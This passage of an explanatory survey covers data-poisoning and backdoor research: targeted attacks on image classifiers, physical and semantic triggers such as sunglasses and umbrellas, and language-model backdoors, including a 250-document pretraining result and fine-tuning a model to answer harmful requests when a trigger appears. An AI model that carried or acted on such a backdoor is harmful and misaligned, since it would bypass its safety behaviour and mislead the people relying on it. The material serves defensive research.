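The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. Altering 0.05% of them, by at most 8 per pixel value, gave an 80% success rate against ResNet-18. Making the poisoned images took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimated that the best earlier method would have taken over 500 days.

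They also uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained models without revealing their design. The attacker's label came first in one of five runs and was among the top five guesses in all of them. The test used a single target and larger pixel changes, up to 32. The results suggest that the poison has some effect on an unknown model, but not that an attacker can rely on it.

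### Testing attacks under the same conditions

Each of these papers chose its own network, dataset and limits, so their success rates are hard to compare. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt several attacks in a common framework. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of 100 trials under conditions close to the original ones. They then changed one condition at a time:

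| Condition | Success rate of feature collision |
|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 92% |
| Standard training method, with random cropping and mirroring | 51% |
| Different data for pretraining and fine-tuning | 16% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% |
| Mirror image of the target at test time | 7% |
| ResNet-18 instead of an older, smaller network | 4% |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4% |

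Most of these changes bring the test closer to what a developer would do. The limit on pixel changes matters because some of the original "clean-label" images were visibly distorted, including one of a cat that was unrecognisable.

The result for mirrored targets may be especially relevant to hospitals, because an attacker who prepares poison for one X-ray could fail if the patient moves slightly or has a second X-ray. A loan applicant who attacks a lender's model has an advantage, because the applicant knows exactly what the form will contain.

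Some attacks were less fragile than others. Convex polytope, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons, still succeeded 80% of the time with the smaller pixel changes. Its success rate even rose from 88% to 100% when the pretraining and fine-tuning data were different.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. In the main test, the attacker had a copy of ResNet-18 and could alter 500 CIFAR-10 images by up to 8 intensity levels per pixel. The victim trained a network from scratch, using ResNet-18 or one of two other designs. Averaged over the three designs, feature collision succeeded 1.3% of the time, convex polytope 0.7% and gradient matching 26%. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 but only 8% against the least similar design.

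Attacks did better when the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. With 25 poisons among 2,500 images, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time according to the main results, or 16% according to the appendix. Bullseye polytope, a refinement that places the target near the centre of the poisons' features, succeeded 85% of the time, but only 8.5% when the attacker did not have the victim's network. Knowing the pretrained network therefore seems to matter more than the choice of attack.

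The benchmark also showed that experiments with the same poisoning rate may not be comparable if their datasets differ in size. At a rate of 1%, convex polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Over the same increase in dataset size, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%.

To see how many images one website could supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. No source provided more than 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 equal classes. This is about the share of LAION-400M that Carlini and colleagues could have bought through expired domains, and a fifth of the lowest rate mentioned above for ImageNet.

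### Replications since the benchmark

Later tests found gradient matching more effective than the benchmark did. *SAGE* followed the benchmark's protocol with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and reports success rates before any defence. With pixel changes of up to 8, gradient matching succeeded in 75% of 20 trials, compared with 45% in the benchmark for the same network design. With changes of up to 16, it succeeded in 95%. Feature collision remained weak, at 15% and 25%, although the victim trained only the last layer. Bullseye polytope succeeded in every trial at both limits.

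Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error, but a larger replication supports the result. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, researchers used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attacks succeeded 78.9% of the time on average. The attacker knew the training data, the network design and the training settings.

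Success rates varied widely around that average. Of the 900 combinations of target and wrong label, 59% succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. To find out which targets were hard, the researchers trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image got the right label during training. Images that the networks classified correctly almost throughout training were harder to attack. For planes, the success rate was 47% for the 50 images classified correctly most often and 94% for the 50 classified correctly least often.

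The difference grew when the attacker had fewer poisons, as these results for photographs of dogs show:

| Poisoning rate | Success on consistently classified dogs | Success on inconsistently classified dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Part of this is unsurprising, since little poisoning is needed to change a prediction that is already unstable. In about one in eight combinations in the larger experiment, the clean network already gave the attacker's label, and the researchers removed these before comparing wrong labels. A network's confidence at the end of training did not predict which images were easy targets. Some images with a confidence of over 99.9% were easy targets because the network's predictions for them had been unstable earlier in training. The pattern did not hold on a dataset with 200 classes,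 possibly because 500 images per class were too few for the network to learn the classes well.

An attacker who needs one specific result may face a harder target than one who can pick an easy target from many.

### Why broad damage is easier to notice

Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal an availability attack but not a targeted one. At a 20% poisoning rate, flipped labels caused Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression to misclassify 141 more of the 2,000 test digits. If accuracy is around 90%, the choice of test images alone typically changes the number of errors by about 13 in either direction, so an increase of 141 is easy to detect.

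By contrast, the networks poisoned by gradient matching in *SAGE* still had an average accuracy of 94.9%. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 95.0% for clean networks of the same design.

An attacker can change one prediction without changing others only if the model is flexible. In the one-number X-ray model, moving the threshold far enough to change the result for a patient with a score of 6 also changes it for everyone between 5 and 6. A neural network has millions of parameters, so its decision boundary can curve around a single image. Simple models may therefore make targeted attacks easier to notice, even when they don't prevent them.

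Broad damage can still go unnoticed if the developer has nothing to compare the model with. A bank that trains its first loan model on poisoned records doesn't know how accurate the model should have been. If the bank also takes its test data from those records, and 20% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model would score only 80%. The bank might conclude that repayment is hard to predict.

Someone may eventually spot a single wrong prediction, for example when a patient whose chest X-ray was classified as clear turns out to have pneumonia. But a network with 95% accuracy gets 500 of 10,000 test images wrong without any attack, so one more mistake gives little reason to suspect poisoning.

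## Experiments on backdoor triggers and how they activate on real inputs

Unlike a targeted attack, a backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger. However, the trigger has to reach the model in a form that activates the backdoor, and it may first pass through a camera, file compression and the developer's software.

### How a trigger takes effect

In the X-ray example, the attacker adds the bright square (the trigger) to some pneumonia films in the training data and relabels them "clear" (the target label). The hospital trains its model as usual. Later, someone adds the square to a new patient's film, and the model labels it clear.

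A model with a linear score shows in numbers why training produces this rule. Suppose that the X-ray model calculates a score $s$ and turns it into a probability $p$ that the film is clear:

$$s = a + vt, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the film has the square and 0 otherwise, $v$ is the weight that training gives to the square, and $a$ is the contribution of everything else in the film. With the standard loss function for such models, the slope of the total loss with respect to $v$ is

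$$\sum_i (p_i - z_i)\, t_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for films labelled "clear" and 0 for films labelled "pneumonia".

Every clean film has $t = 0$ and adds nothing to this sum, so only the poisoned films determine $v$. Suppose that everything else in a poisoned film contributes −3, which alone would give a probability of 0.047 for "clear". Since the attacker has labelled the film "clear", its term is −0.953, and training raises $v$ to reduce the loss. Once $v$ reaches 8, the film's score is 5, its probability is 0.993 and its term is only −0.007, so $v$ hardly grows after that.

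A new patient's film may also score −3 without the square, and the model then gives it a 0.047 probability of being clear. Adding the square raises the score by 8 to 5, so the model labels the film clear with a probability of 0.993.

The attack weakens if the trigger also occurs in clean data. Suppose ten poisoned films and ten genuine pneumonia films have the square, and all of them would otherwise score −3. Their terms cancel when $p$ is 0.5, so $v$ stops at 3 and the model gives both labels equal probability for films with the square. With 90 poisoned films and ten genuine ones, $p$ settles at 0.9.

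### The first experiments in 2017

Gu and colleagues first tested a backdoor on images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, which was dark in every clean image. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label, and in every case the network gave the false label to more than 99.9% of the triggered test images. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

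In another version, the trigger made the network add one to the digit in the image, so a 3 with the trigger was classified as a 4. This worked more than 99% of the time. The simple linear model above could not learn such a rule, because the square always pushes its score towards the same label, whereas a neural network can combine the trigger with the rest of the image.

Gu and colleagues then used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. The triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 90–94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This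 single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often.

After fine-tuning, the backdoor trigger still caused errors, but much less reliably than before. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean data to classify Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor.

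Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who ran the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered a weaker attacker who could only add a few images and knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked a face recognition network trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 photographs of faces and labelled them all as one person. When shown faces with the same sunglasses, the network identified about 90% of them as that person. Its accuracy on unaltered images stayed within half a percentage point of the original 97.8%.

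The 57 images made up only 0.01% of the data, but they would have made up about 11% of a typical target's images, because the dataset averaged roughly 470 images per person. An attacker who wants to add a customer to a bank's face recognition system may therefore need few images in total, but someone who looked through that customer's file could find that about one in nine images was wrong.

Later experiments confirm that these attacks do not require a large neural network. Khan and Abusaqer, whose results for digits appear above, also put their white square on pictures of clothing. They tested three simple classifiers on both datasets at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the attack success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, and in three of the 18 conditions it rose slightly. The lowest success rate was for clothing at a 5% poisoning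 rate, possibly because some clothes reach into the corner of the picture, which weakens the link between a bright corner and the target label.

### Faint and changing triggers

A white square is easy to spot in a training image. Chen and colleagues therefore also blended the trigger into the whole picture:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha) x$$

where $x$ is the original image, $k$ is the trigger pattern and $\alpha$ is its strength. If a pixel has a value of 100 in the image and 200 in the pattern, a strength of 0.2 changes it to 120.

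The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data, where someone might inspect it, and a stronger one later. With 115 poisoned images containing random noise at a strength of 0.2, the attack success rate depended heavily on the strength of the noise in the test images:

| Strength of the pattern in test images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 53.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% |

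The linear model behaves the same way. If the square in the poisoned films is at only a fifth of full brightness, $v$ has to reach 40 to add 8 to their scores, and a square at full brightness then adds 40.

Other attackers vary the trigger from one image to the next, so that there is no fixed patch to detect. *WaNet* (2021) introduced a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. The warp shifts each picture's contents, so the changed pixels differ between images. In *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna, 2026), the trigger is a circle placed on the body of a mushroom, in that mushroom's most common colour. The attack is meant to make a detector identify a death cap as an edible species.

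Dridi and colleagues argue that warping is hard to reproduce outside a computer because nobody can bend a whole scene in front of a camera. *WaNet* describes photographing its images on a screen and calls the attack a practical threat, but an attacker using a screen must first warp the image digitally. Such an attack could matter for a bank that accepts photographs of documents, but much less for a camera that films a street.

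### Clean-label backdoors

An attacker who cannot change labels can add the trigger to images that already belong to the target class. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, using photographs of ten volunteers. To make a network mistake one volunteer for another whenever the first wore sunglasses, they added correctly labelled photographs of the second volunteer in sunglasses to the training data. The attack never succeeded for four of five pairs of volunteers.

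The linear model suggests why. If a person's face alone already gives the right label a score of 5, the photograph's term in the slope is only −0.007. A mislabelled photograph with a score of −3 raises the trigger's weight about 140 times as much. According to Dao and colleagues, the earliest clean-label backdoors overcame this weak effect by blurring out the natural features of the target class, which forced the model to rely on the trigger.

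Dao and colleagues had more success with gradient matching, the method described above for single targets. They used it to alter photographs of the target person, none of which contained sunglasses. When they altered 10% of these photographs by up to 16 intensity levels per pixel, the attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time for each of the five pairs. With a limit of 8 levels, the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

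The choice of object also mattered. The table gives the success rates of seven objects at the 8-level limit for two pairs of volunteers:

| Trigger | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 93.7% | 58.5% |
| Fake beard | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Hat | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Sunglasses | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Earrings | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Headband | 8.3% | 0% |
| Sticker | 0% | 65.1% |

Dao and colleagues found that a trigger works better if it hides features the network uses to recognise the attacker, or if it resembles something in the target person's photographs. In one attacker-target pair, the network identified the attacker in sunglasses as the target 26% of the time before anyone had poisoned the data, probably because the target wore similar glasses.

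The method did poorly on animals. The researchers tried to make a network classify cats as one of five other species when they appeared next to a tennis ball, which leaves the cat fully visible. Even at the 16-level limit, the success rates were between 10% and 36%.

### Ordinary content as a trigger

A semantic trigger is a feature that could occur naturally in an input. *FaceHack* (2020) used smiles, arched eyebrows and narrowed eyes as triggers for face recognition models. A bank's loan model might react to a certain job title, and a language model to an ordinary word. Such triggers need no sticker or editing, so the image itself contains nothing unusual for an inspector to find.

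In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used the positions of two objects as a semantic trigger against an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The top of the person's box had to lie within the height of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box had to lie within its width.

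The attacker in this experiment changed only labels, as a dishonest worker at a labelling firm could. Of 118,287 training photographs, 1,779 already showed a person under an umbrella, and the researchers relabelled these people as stop signs. The detector learned to label people under umbrellas as stop signs, while its average precision on clean photographs fell by at most 0.9 percentage points.

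However, the attack became reliable only when suitable photographs made up more than about 0.9% of the existing data, so the attacker had to find enough of them. A trigger that common will also appear without the attacker's involvement. If the detector's future pictures resemble its training data, about 1.5% of them will contain a person under an umbrella, and the share will probably be far higher in rainy weather.

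This also makes a planted backdoor harder to distinguish from the "natural" trojans that Reese and colleagues describe. If a model fails to detect people under umbrellas, its owner would need the original labels to find out which one is the cause.

### Objects in front of a camera

A backdoored model may give its ordinary answer even when the trigger is present, or it may give the attacker's answer by accident when nobody is trying to attack it. An attacker who makes the model more sensitive to the trigger reduces the first kind of error but risks more accidental activations.

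Chen and colleagues ran an early test of whether real glasses would fail as backdoor triggers. They photographed five friends from five angles, both in sunglasses and in reading glasses. Pasting pictures of the glasses onto training images was not enough, so for each person tested, they also added 20 real photographs of the other four wearing the glasses. With 40 poisoned images in total, the sunglasses worked from every angle for two of the five people. For the other three, some angles still failed with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses, which cover less of the face, did worse.

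Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers in a larger study. They tested seven objects as triggers: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dots, white tape, two temporary tattoos and clip-on earrings. They labelled photographs of people wearing an object as one chosen person, and these made up 25% of the training data. Across three network designs, the sunglasses, bandana, dots and tattoos succeeded 94–100% of the time, the tape 81–98% and the earrings only 58–85%. The earrings also reduced clean accuracy, in one case to 63%.

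The researchers suspected that the earrings failed because of their position, since face recognition networks rely mostly on the centre of the face. They tested this by editing the photographs to move the objects. On one network, moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised their success rate from 69% to 99%, while moving the sunglasses to the neck lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. On another network, objects off the face still worked at least 86% of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell to between 63% and 82%, so the owner would probably have noticed a problem.

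Most outsiders could not poison anywhere near 25% of a dataset. Wenger and colleagues therefore also mixed their ten volunteers into a dataset with 65 public figures and chose one of the public figures as the target. The attacker could poison only the volunteers' photographs. The sunglasses and bandana still succeeded at least 98% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

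The attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the trigger for the training data. In another test, Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of the sunglasses and bandana onto clean images, and people wearing the real objects activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted pictures did. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who needed real photographs as well. But Wenger and colleagues allowed poisoning rates of up to 40%, and their subjects mostly faced the camera.

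### Distance, angle and light

A sticker that covers 400 pixels of a photo when it is 2 metres from the camera covers only about 16 at 10 metres, because its height and width in the image both shrink to a fifth. Light and angle also change its colour and shape, and *BadCLIP++* (2026) adds that ordinary printers introduce uneven colours, blurred edges and small size errors.

Researchers disagree on how well backdoor triggers work under physical conditions. *Dangerous Cloak* (2022) tested everyday objects as triggers for four object detectors, using 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, and described the attack as exceptionally robust to movement, distance, angle, lighting and creases. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reported that existing attacks lacked robustness to physical factors and worked well only in the digital world. *BadDet+* (2026) cites another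 study in which artificial triggers transferred poorly to real traffic signs.

The training data may explain much of the difference. According to Zhao, Lang and colleagues, *Dangerous Cloak* poisoned its data with many real photographs, and added more from situations in which the attack had worked badly. A model that has seen the trigger only as a flat patch of fixed size is unlikely to recognise it at an angle. The 2023 paper varied the size of the trigger during training to imitate distance. *DETOUR* (2026) used a mug as the trigger and trained the detector on it in many positions and sizes, so that the attack would work anywhere in the picture.

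Zhao, Lang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the relative position of two objects, which changes little with light or distance. They filmed a person under an umbrella and counted the frames in which each of two detectors labelled the person a stop sign:

| Conditions | Distance | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, turning up to 90° each way | 1–11 m | 100% | 100% |
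| Corridor, lit from behind | 4–12 m | 100% | 100% |
| Strong sunlight, turning | 3–9 m | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Shade and strong sunlight | 4–8 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| Indoors, turning all the way round | 5.5 m | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| Indoors, walking further away | 1–17 m | 98.7% | 99.5% |

These rates are less precise than they look. The study's nine videos have 17,100 frames in total, but at 60 frames per second that is less than five minutes of film, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The videos show only a few combinations of people and umbrellas, filmed with one model of phone. They are good evidence that the attack tolerates changes in distance and light, but weaker evidence that it would work with other people, cameras and streets.

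### Compression, cropping and other processing

Software may compress, crop or shrink a picture before it reaches the model. Wenger and colleagues blurred their test photographs, compressed them as JPEG files and added random noise, without changing the backdoored networks. The sunglasses and bandana triggers still worked even when the damage reduced the networks' accuracy on ordinary faces. With some smaller objects, the attack succeeded less often as accuracy on ordinary faces fell. A developer could not rely on compression to disable a large trigger without also making the model less accurate.

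Shrinking an image can greatly weaken a small trigger. Suppose a hospital's software reduces X-rays from 2,016 to 224 pixels across by averaging nine-by-nine blocks of pixels. If a white three-by-three square on a black background lies within one block, it becomes a single pixel with 9/81, or 11%, of the original brightness. In the linear model, it then adds only 0.9 instead of 8, so the X-ray scores −2.1 and has a 0.11 probability of being labelled clear.

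But this happens only if the model learned the square at full brightness. If the hospital shrinks its training films in the same way, the model learns from faint squares and gives them a larger weight, much as Chen and colleagues' network learned from faint patterns. When processing weakens an attack, the usual reason is that training data and later inputs were processed differently.

Cropping can defeat a trigger even when films are processed identically in training and in use. If the software cuts off the edges of every film, it removes the square from the training data too, and the poisoned films become ordinary mislabelled films of pneumonia. Similarly, a bank that rounds loan amounts to whole dollars before training removes the 37 cents from the earlier example.

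Some standard processing helps the attacker. Before training their two linear classifiers, Khan and Abusaqer rescaled each pixel by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a corner pixel is black in every clean digit and white in the 5% of training images with the trigger, its average is 0.05 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} = 0.22$. When that pixel is white, its rescaled value is (1 − 0.05) / 0.22, or about 4.4, compared with only 1 for a pixel that is white in half the images. With equal weights, the trigger pixel would have more than four times as much influence on the score.

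Random changes to the training images can also make a trigger more reliable. Wenger and colleagues mirrored their training photographs, including the poisoned ones, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10%. The networks were therefore trained on each trigger object in many positions.

### Accidental activation

Digital triggers rarely appear by chance. Gu and colleagues chose a corner of the image that was always dark to make this unlikely. Everyday objects are more likely to appear by chance, and Wenger and colleagues tested how precisely their networks had learned them. They photographed the volunteers with 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery, and counted how often each one activated a backdoor.

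In the networks with a bandana backdoor, more than half of the accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were especially likely to do so. For the sunglasses backdoor, the average activation rate was 20%. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses tested, only one ever activated it.

This precision depended on the clean data. Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed these three and trained new networks, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average activation rate for the 26 other accessories rose above 50%. The original networks had apparently learned from the correctly labelled photographs of people in glasses that glasses alone do not indicate the target person. This may also be why the wrong glasses never activated the backdoors of Chen and colleagues, who used a dataset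 with more than a thousand people.

Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas to the training data, which greatly reduced accidental activation but did not eliminate it. An attacker can use the same method, but would need to get these extra photographs into the dataset too.

Clean-label backdoors also activate by accident. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, objects that resembled the fake beard activated its backdoor 50.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for objects that resembled the sunglasses. The attacker did not want other people to be able to activate the backdoor with the trigger object, but they did so 12.5% of the time with the beard and 13.9% with the sunglasses. When the researchers changed how they made the poison, these rates fell to 3.9% and 2.5%, but the rates for similar-looking objects hardly changed.

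The umbrella backdoor was more selective. Zhao, Lang and colleagues measured how often it activated when a person and an umbrella were both in view but not in the right position. The average rate ranged from 0.5% to 3.9% across versions of the attack, with a maximum of 11.0% in one video. Most of these false activations came from frames in which the umbrella was almost in the right position, and the backdoor also failed in such borderline positions. The rates exclude people who simply hold an umbrella overhead, because the backdoor is designed to activate then. Text triggers can be even more selective. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), single-word triggers activated on about 1% of ordinary requests and two-word triggers on 0.2–0.3%.

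Even at a low rate, accidental activations can outnumber the attacker's deliberate ones. Suppose a hospital processes 20,000 X-rays a year, an attacker puts the trigger on ten of them, and 0.5% of the rest activate the backdoor by accident. That is about 100 accidental activations. If one in ten of those patients has pneumonia, the model wrongly clears about ten people whom the attacker never meant to affect. Wenger and colleagues point out that such errors could make the model's owner suspicious, perhaps even before the model goes into use. But the hospital would first have to notice that the ten misread X-rays had something in common.

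## Experiments on large language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so an attacker can plant a backdoor by supplying text in which the trigger comes just before the desired output. In most pretraining experiments before 2025, researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

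### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The researchers came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of data, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three training runs each.

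Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens that formed gibberish. The researchers scattered these documents randomly through the training data. A model with the backdoor should write normally until it encounters the trigger, then produce gibberish. An attacker could use this to stop a chatbot from summarising any web page that contains the trigger.

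To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model the openings of 300 clean texts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the output and $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given the text before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens are much less predictable, so gibberish might have a perplexity of several hundred. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

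The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded on every model with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Graphs published by Anthropic show a final increase of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the final increase ranged from about 355 to 460 across the four model sizes. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed low throughout.

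The graphs also show that the two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. A large model may therefore need far fewer than 250, but the researchers did not train models with totals between 100 and 250.

### Count and percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poisoning rate was

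$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. The table shows how this share shrinks as the dataset grows. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need if success depended on keeping the share that worked for the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
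|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Earlier experiments often used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of this length. If 250 are enough, one person could write them, and the more of the web a developer collects, the more likely the dataset is to include some of that person's pages. The attacker still has to get the documents into the data, which could take roughly 190,000 attempts, as estimated earlier for blog comments.

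Clean data dilutes a backdoor very little, perhaps for the same reason that clean films did not change the square's weight in the linear X-ray model. Training on a web page without the trigger does little to change how a language model responds to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution.

The researchers also checked the result on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had been trained on.

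In one test, the attack needed far more than 250 poisoned passages. The researchers trained Pythia only on poisoned passages, in batches of 1,024, and the attack became reliable after four batches, or about 4,100 passages. Training adjusts the parameters once per batch, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor. If so, packing many poisoned passages into one batch would waste most of them.

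### What the experiment leaves open

Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore safety rules. It also notes that the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for such behaviours or for models larger than 13 billion parameters, a modest size by commercial standards.

The researchers also placed the poison directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker's documents would have to get past a developer's filters. A filter that checks language and quality would probably catch random tokens from many languages. Some developers also have another model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison from gibberish documents but preserved about two thirds of planted claims written in ordinary prose.

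Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer. This is plausible, though the Pythia results suggest that one long page might work less well than the same text spread over many training steps.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

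In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. A model can pick up traits from such data when a copy of itself generated the data, but the fine-tuned model never answered in German.

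The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when a prompt mentioned another name or no name.

They explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, and the name has little effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task alone does not lead to German, which leaves the name. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

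$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the pull of the original model against learning from the task and from the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ cannot exceed 1/16, however much clean data there is. These values resemble the results partly because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

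The formula is consistent with the 250-document result. When clean data is plentiful and similar enough, the last term becomes negligible and only the number of poisoned examples matters. A pretraining dataset may already contain so much ordinary text that adding more makes no difference.

Clean data also strengthened a backdoor in an experiment without a copied model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird from a user named Michael, each answered with an outdated name. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of its later answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples that gave current bird names raised the share to 71.9%, while adding unrelated instructions and answers did not have this effect. The language experiments used two small models, so they show that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, but not that it usually does.

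The percentage of poisoned data still seems to matter for some attacks. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Rando and Tramèr poisoned people's ratings of a model's answers and failed to plant a general backdoor when they controlled less than about 5% of the ratings.

General damage to a model also depends on the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed a power law:

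$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

In a smooth theoretical model, $a$ would be 2, because poisoning shifts the parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and a small shift away from the best parameters raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of its size. Halving the poisoning rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. The exponent they measured was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data that a smooth theory does not capture. In either case, adding clean text reduces this kind of damage but may do nothing against a backdoor.

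### Poisoning during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model that already refuses harmful requests, to comply when a request ended with the trigger. The data contained harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers; an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals; and ordinary questions and answers. Clarke and colleagues later found this kind of contrast between examples with and without the trigger to be important.

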